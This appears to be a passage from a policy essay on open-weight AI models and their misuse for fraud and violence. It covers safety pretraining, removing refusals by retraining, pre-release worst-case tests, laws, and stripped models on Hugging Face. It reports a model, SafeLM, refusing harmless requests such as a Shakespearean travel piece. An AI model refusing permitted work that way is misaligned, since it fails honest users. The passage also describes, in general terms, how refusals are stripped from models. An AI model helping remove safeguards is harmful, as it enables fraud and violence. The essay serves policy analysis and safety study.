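If filtering can't remove the knowledge needed for fraud, a developer might try to teach the model the right attitude during pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried this with SafeLM, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used language models to score web pages for harmfulness and to rewrite harmful ones instead of deleting them. A page about lynching postcards, for instance, became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone asks for help with fraud, physical harm or another wrong, and is politely refused and told why. They also rewrote these dialogues as moral lessons in the style of ordinary web articles.

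Attempts to get harmful answers from SafeLM succeeded 8.4% of the time, versus 38.8% for a comparable model. That is a large improvement for people who use the model unmodified, and unlike a biology filter, the approach directly covers fraud and physical harm.

It doesn't seem to make refusal last. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from this project and found that a filtered version did not consistently resist hostile retraining better than unfiltered ones. SafeLM was also one of the three models whose refusals did not last in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*. Teaching a disposition earlier may make it harder to change, but someone with the weights can still change it.

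SafeLM also refused harmless requests. In two examples from *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), it wouldn't write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, on the grounds that this was inappropriate, or design an advertisement for nappies, because they are products for children. Mistakes like these push honest users towards stripped models. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a different method, which adds regular reflections on safety to the model's training text. Before any later safety training, this method cut the success rate of attacks from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant cut it to 1.01%. Those figures are for models nobody had tampered with, so they don't show whether the effect would survive in a stripped copy.

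### Measuring the worst case before release

A developer can also measure how dangerous a stripped copy would be before deciding whether to publish, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI asked whether a capable attacker could train the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also asked whether publishing the model would significantly extend what open-weight models could already do in biology.

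The imagined attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing. For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of the model to browse the web and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached the High level.

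Training for hacking made little difference. The copy practised on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but neither it nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints from the researchers. The copy ran out of time, misused its tools or abandoned promising ideas. These weaknesses affect long tasks of any kind, so they may disappear in a successor model that is better at such tasks.

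The researchers gave the other open-weight models no such extra training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. Other choices could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They share the worry that many small added risks could build up to a dangerous level, and they think even small open-weight models may eventually reach that level.

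This approach is the most dependable of the methods described here because it doesn't require any safeguard to last. However, its conclusions apply only to one model at one time. They were useful to OpenAI in assessing the release of gpt-oss in August 2025, but they are of very little use in assessing a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.

OpenAI's framework for severe risks covered only biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself, so the researchers had no reason to train a copy of the model to run romance scams as well as possible.

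A developer could run such a test fairly cheaply. It would remove the refusals from a private copy, train the copy to win trust and ask for money, and test it on a fixed group of simulated victims. It would then compare the results with those of older open-weight models given the same training, a comparison OpenAI didn't make. For a short scam, the difference might well be small, because several published models can already run one without any tampering. For a scam that lasts weeks, a new model might be much more capable than the last one, and the developer would know this before publishing the weights.

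A test for violence would be harder to design. Experts could compare the copy's plans with what a web search provides, as Tech Against Terrorism did. But no multiple-choice test can measure encouragement, so they would have to read long conversations with people who seem to be wavering and judge whether the model had pushed them toward violence or away from it.

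## Can restrictions on release work, and what do they cost?

A developer can test how dangerous a copy of its model would be with its safeguards removed, and keep the weights private if the risk seems too high. Governments could force developers who would rather publish to keep their weights private. They could also intervene after release, because offenders usually get models through an intermediary. Most people get open-weight models from a repository, a site such as Hugging Face where developers post weights, or use them through an inference provider. A rule can apply to developers, repositories or inference providers, and who bears the burden depends on which of them it applies to.

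### What the law asks of developers

The main laws in the United States, the European Union and China all let developers publish capable models. They require testing, paperwork or reports, and most of the laws concern catastrophes.

The American federal government relies on cooperation from AI developers. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes it policy to promote AI "by working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). Developers can choose to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order states that it creates no power to require a licence or permit for distributing a model, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening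 Cybersecurity Defenses*.

The White House finished the framework for this review in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. MacCarthy reads it as excluding open-weight models. That would be an odd choice, since review before release is most useful for models the developer can't fix afterwards.

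The order mainly concerns attacks on computer systems. It also makes AI-enabled cybercrime an enforcement priority, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), and this may include some online fraud. The review probably doesn't cover a plan to kill a former partner.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of the documentation that other developers must give regulators and customers. To qualify, they must publish the model under a free licence, along with its weights and details of its design. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also tell a developer to withdraw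 or recall a model, although developers cannot recall weights they have already published.

A common estimate of the computing power used in training is

calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are those the model uses for each token. A model with 27 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes about 4.9 × 10^24 calculations, or half the EU threshold. The Qwen model that did so well as a dishonest seller in Squire's test is that size, though Alibaba may have trained it on more text or less. So the threshold picks out the models most likely to make a new kind of disaster possible, and can miss smaller ones that are quite good enough for fraud. It also misses most people who strip models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original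 computing power, and removing refusals takes far less.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Automated fraud on a very large scale might count as harmful manipulation, but a single murder wouldn't fall under any of the four.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 calculations, and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and tell the state about critical incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers murder and theft by false pretences only where the model itself commits them without meaningful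 human oversight. It also excludes information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form.

A model that helped sixty people plan sixty separate murders would therefore not count, and neither would most fraud. Americans lose more than the $1 billion limit to romance scams each year, but those losses are spread over tens of thousands of reports and would be hard to treat as a single incident.

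New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is much the same. Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the harms it covers are also mass casualties and billion-dollar losses.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are the exception. If a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China finds a customer using it for something illegal, the company must limit or close the account, keep records and tell the authorities. This duty covers fraud and murder as well as catastrophes. But it applies only to whoever runs the service, so it doesn't cover someone running the weights on a private computer or in another country.

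| Rules | Effect on publishing weights | Ordinary murder and fraud |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | None required; the review is voluntary and may leave out open-weight models | Outside the review; enforcement against cybercrime may reach some fraud |
| EU AI Act | Lighter paperwork, until the model poses systemic risk | Mostly outside; very large-scale manipulation might count |
| California's SB 53 | Allowed, with published safety plans and incident reports | Outside, unless one incident is enormous |
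| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Outside, for the same reason |
| China's interim measures | Not aimed at publication | Inside, but only for public services in mainland China |

### When developers elsewhere keep publishing

Withholding a model keeps an ability from offenders only until somebody else publishes a model that has it. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The estimates from 2026 are shorter. UK AISI and CAISI put the two GLM models four to seven months behind, and the Hugging Face report relayed by 凤凰网 gives two to five months for Chinese models. These figures measure different skills, so they don't form a clear trend.

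A company gains that lag by keeping its best model closed, but a government that stops its own developers from publishing may gain much less. Suppose four developers each build a model with the same dangerous ability and would publish it immediately: a Chinese company in month 0, another Chinese company in month 2, an American one in month 5 and a French one in month 9.

| Who restricts release | First published model | Delay gained |
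|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 0 | None |
| The United States | Month 0 | None |
| The United States and the EU | Month 0 | None |
| China | Month 5 | 5 months |
| The United States and China | Month 9 | 9 months |

The delay depends only on when the first developer outside the rule releases a comparable model, regardless of how many developers the rule covers or how big they are. The hypothetical order of release resembles the real one, because Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models. An American restriction alone would therefore do little at present, unless an American company was about to publish a model well ahead of those of its Chinese rivals.

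People who strip models seem to use whatever is available. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, found that Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new stripped material on Hugging Face in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. The study attributes the rise to Qwen being so widely available, rather than to a growing preference for Chinese models. If American weights disappeared, most of these people would probably use whatever models were left.

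The possibility that developers will relocate is only a partial objection to restricting release. Most can't move a laboratory abroad to avoid a rule, and a small delay may be worth having if defenders use it. The objection is weaker for an ability that only one company's models have, and strongest for the abilities a fraudster needs, which dozens of published models already have.

The United States can also affect foreign releases by making the next model harder to train. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown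 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

If those sources are right, the chip rule could delay open-weight models by more than any American release restriction would. But it slows models that would help hospitals as much as models that would help hackers, and it slows closed Chinese models too. It also doesn't affect weights that are already public. A few weeks is too short to judge how well it works, and Moonshot has an obvious interest in people believing that the rule will hurt.

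### What everyone else loses

No major AI power seems to have banned the publication of powerful models, so nobody has been able to measure the downsides of a ban, but there is evidence about some of them.

Of the costs of restricting release, higher prices are the easiest to estimate. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on the OpenRouter marketplace. At that ratio, customers who spend $1 billion on open-weight models would need $6 billion to buy the same amount of text from closed ones. The actual loss would be smaller, because many would buy less or choose a cheap closed model, but closed models might become more expensive without open competitors. Nagle and Yue also found that customers often paid for a closed model when a cheaper open one performed better, which suggests that they care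 about more than price.

Restrictions on release could affect many people. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, says Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and that more than 200,000 companies use it. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, so he has a financial interest in the case he makes for openness. The figures also cover the whole site, and most of those users would hardly notice if a rule withheld only a few of the largest models.

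Restricting the release of weights would hinder research on tampering, because tests like those by Hossain and colleagues need the weights, and no company would let outsiders run them on a closed model. Most of this work uses small models, so a rule that applied only to the largest would allow nearly all of it to continue. But researchers then couldn't check whether their findings hold for the largest models, which are the ones people worry about. Özcan and colleagues mention early experimental methods that would encrypt weights so that only people with a key could modify them. If these methods worked and no researcher shared the key, they might let a developer give researchers access while preventing others from modifying the model.

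Restricting the release of weights wouldn't end tampering either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's customisation service. The paper concludes that restricting weights blocks one route to tampering but leaves the underlying weakness in place. That is true, but the company behind a closed model can inspect what customers train it on and close the service if problems arise, whereas nobody can monitor how downloaded weights are retrained or recall them.

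Restricting release would reduce privacy, but almost no one has measured by how much. A hospital that runs its own model to protect its records probably uses one small enough for a single server, so a rule aimed at the largest models would affect it little at first. The effect might grow, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

Countries without a leading laboratory have the most to lose from a general restriction. Their governments and companies would depend on services in the United States or China, which could cut off their access. This worry is plausible, since Conner says it is still unclear whether the American review stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A country that has already downloaded a model can keep using it either way.

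A restriction can take a tool away from the victim of a crime as well as from the criminal. Hugging Face would have been worse off after the attack on it without an open-weight model to turn to, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

A broad restriction is therefore hard to justify as a way to prevent murder and ordinary fraud, because the losses would be widespread and offenders would keep the models they already have. A narrow restriction, covering only a few models with a new and dangerous ability, would do much less harm. Whether it helped would depend on how soon a developer it didn't cover released a model with the same ability.

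### The supply of stripped copies

A rule could also apply to repositories. 10a Labs tried to measure how many stripped models they hold. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms used to advertise such models, including some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything posted by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates. They then used GPT-5, a closed model from OpenAI, to sort the candidates by type and remove false matches, which made up 30% of the total.

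| What GPT-5 found | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Blends of stripped models with others | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

The counts run from January 2024 to early March 2026. Compression makes a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the compressed copies are the versions that most people can use. There are 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and most come from different people than the originals do. At least 1,055 accounts had stripped a model and at least 1,011 had repackaged one, but only 24% of the accounts that had stripped a model had also repackaged one.

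Deleting one model therefore achieves little. If Hugging Face removes an original, an average of 2.4 copies remain under other people's names, some of them on other sites. One account had published 936 copies before it disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that further copies of those models still exist elsewhere.

Repackaging is also the easiest step to disrupt, because three accounts made 52% of the copies. Closing all three would do more than closing hundreds of accounts that had each stripped one model. The effect might not last, because nothing these accounts do is secret and other people could take over the work, particularly as some of them already run it as a semi-automatic service that takes requests. New originals have also been appearing faster, at about 338 a month since stripping became easier in November 2025, up from 89 a month before.

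10a Labs then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. GPT-5 classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, which covers hacking, fraud, malicious software and content that exploits the missing safeguards. The study has no separate count for fraud. The other 75% could serve honest or harmful purposes.

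The 25% figure is uncertain because nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand. If GPT-5 had misclassified a tenth of the malicious applications and a tenth of the harmless ones, the true number of malicious applications would be about 308, or 19%. An application on GitHub may also have no users. On the other hand, the search could have missed malicious applications, since it left out private code, Chinese hosting sites and anything that didn't use the expected words. A competent fraud gang would have no reason to publish its software, so the study is better evidence about hobbyists and small-time hackers than about organised crime.

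It reports that the number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new stripped models and coincided with the growth of a service that made these models easy to install. Ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of models available, so a repository might reduce the use of stripped models by making them harder to find and install, even if it can't get rid of them.

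In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, refusals stopped 392 of the requests from impulsive people when 30% of those people could get equal help elsewhere. If hiding the stripped copies cut that 30% to 20%, refusals would stop 448. Hardly anything would change for the determined group.

### What Hugging Face forbids, and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. Uploaders must also reduce the risk that others will use their content to make child sexual abuse material or promote terrorism, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can delete content and suspend accounts.

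A general-purpose model with its refusals removed doesn't clearly fall under the first rule, because the person who made it may have designed it for novelists. The duty to reduce risk seems more likely to apply. Someone who takes a model that refuses to produce terrorist propaganda and uploads a version that doesn't refuse has arguably increased the risk. Neither clause covers a model that will help someone write romance-scam messages to lonely widowers.

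Hugging Face's enforcement is patchy. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. This is lower than 10a Labs' total, probably because it counts only models with certain tags. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for attacking computers. In November the maker of that version still had other models without safeguards on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. So did several competitors, whose model descriptions also mentioned attacks. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

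That case suggests that a maker could avoid removal by choosing a blander name. A rule about purpose is easy to evade this way because a model for "offensive" work may have the same weights as one for "research". A rule about behaviour would be harder to evade. Hugging Face could test any popular upload with a fixed set of harmful requests, then hide models that comply with nearly all of them or limit access to people who identify themselves. It would have to pay for the tests and decide how to treat honest security testers. The company already has uploads scanned for malicious code, according to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's page *Hugging Face*, but those scans protect people who download files and don't check how the model answers.

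Stricter rules on one site tend to move material to another. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models made to depict real people because some users were making sexual images with them. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. GitHub takes a looser approach. Its policy *Active Malware or Exploits* says that restrictions on code with both good and bad uses are temporary where feasible and aren't meant to remove such code permanently.

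Displacement still isn't total. Some people never learn where the models went, and a small site that depends on a payment company or an advertiser has its own reasons to restrict what it hosts. The Civitai case shows how effective private pressure can be without any new law, though the payment companies got a result on only one site.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies hope to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is examining whether the sale would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face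 deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

The sale of Hugging Face to Nvidia could make criminal misuse of models either easier or harder. Nvidia has far more money for testing uploads than Hugging Face had, and a big company with government contracts and a reputation to protect may be quicker to act when a minister complains. But Nvidia earns money when people run models, including those stripped of their safeguards. A single owner who can decide which models millions of people see is also close to the concentration of power that worries Howard and other supporters of open weights, even if that owner starts by removing models nobody will miss.

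### Duties on inference providers

Unlike a repository or the developer of a downloaded model, an inference provider can see what its customers ask and close their accounts. A law could require providers to check who their larger customers are, keep records for a limited time, look for patterns of crime, and answer lawful requests from the police. China's measures already require something like this, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour it too.

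A rule on what customers do with models is much narrower than a restriction on release. The weights stay public, so researchers, hospitals and foreign governments can keep running the models themselves. The rule also does not require anyone to judge how dangerous the next model will be. Because it applies to conduct, it can cover romance scams, which no definition of catastrophe would include.

It would help most against fraud. Koorimannil's records work out at more than 1,600 targets a day. An account that starts 1,600 conversations a day could belong to a shop, but if it tells people it is falling in love with them, it probably belongs to a scammer. A gang can hide by splitting the work among 500 accounts with 100 targets each, so the two duties work better together than alone. If the provider also checks identities, the gang needs 500 of them, which cost money and leave a trail.

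Tse and colleagues note that a company that controls the service can also add a watermark or other label to its model's output, whereas a person running the same weights at home can leave it out. A bank or dating site might use such labels to spot automated messages. This would catch careless scammers, and some careful ones until they learned to remove the label by having a small private model rewrite the text.

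The gain is smaller for violence. Someone planning a single attack may send only a few revealing messages, leaving no pattern across hundreds of conversations to detect. Somebody has to read those messages and decide whether to report them. Tumbler Ridge made clear that a legal duty to monitor would need to come with rules about when to call the police and enough staff to follow them.

Offenders can avoid the controls on providers by running a model at home. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the stripped material came from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which fit on a good laptop. A killer who wants advice about knives and alibis doesn't need anything better. A fraudster who wants an agent to run long courtships may well need a model too big to run at home. Provider duties therefore affect only crimes that need more capable models, and they will cover fewer crimes as small models improve.

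An offender could also rent computers and install a model on them. The company that owns the machines would see that the customer was using a lot of computing power, but it would not see the conversations. Requiring the company to read them would take away the privacy that honest customers pay for. The company could check customers' identities, and the American chip rule shows that governments are willing to regulate rented computing according to who the customer is, at least for Chinese customers.

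Some providers sell access to stripped models themselves. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned one and offers it alongside mainstream models. Hobbyists then published 73 repackaged versions of the commissioned model. Another 110 applications mention connecting stripped models to a messaging app, where people with no technical skill can use them. A law could be enforced more easily against the company, which has a bank account and customers, than against an anonymous person running a chatbot from a country that doesn't cooperate.

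The duties would also burden honest providers. A three-person start-up doesn't have the compliance staff that large companies already have, so a heavy rule would push business towards them. Limiting the strictest duties to high-volume customers would help. A few hundred messages a month aren't enough to run a scam compound, so there is little reason to demand a passport from a customer who sends so few.

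### Users, sellers and the courts

Murder and fraud are crimes whatever tools the offender uses, so the law already covers people who commit them with a model's help. But when someone runs a model on their own computer, police usually find the evidence only after the harm is done, and only if they seize the computer.

Some governments want to act earlier, by criminalising possession of certain tools. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing AI tools designed to make sexual images of children. That works because such a tool has one purpose and nobody has a good reason to own it. But a general stripped model has many lawful uses, so a ban on possession would criminalise many people to catch a few, most of whom are planning acts that are already illegal.

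Sellers are a better target. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that companies which deploy a modified model are liable for defects under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, and that those who cause foreseeable harm through misuse also face criminal and civil liability. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so it could apply to a company that sells access to a model stripped of its safeguards, but not to the hobbyist who made it. It covers death, injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so the family of someone killed with a model's help might have a claim, while the victim of a romance scam would have to use another law.

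The best-known lawsuits over AI and violence, from Florida and Tumbler Ridge, are against OpenAI, and they rely on long records of what ChatGPT said. A plaintiff suing the developer of an open-weight model would often have no such record, unless the offender kept one. The developer would also argue that a stranger had removed the model's refusals before the crime. No one knows how a court would treat that argument, and it may depend on what the developer knew about the model before releasing it.
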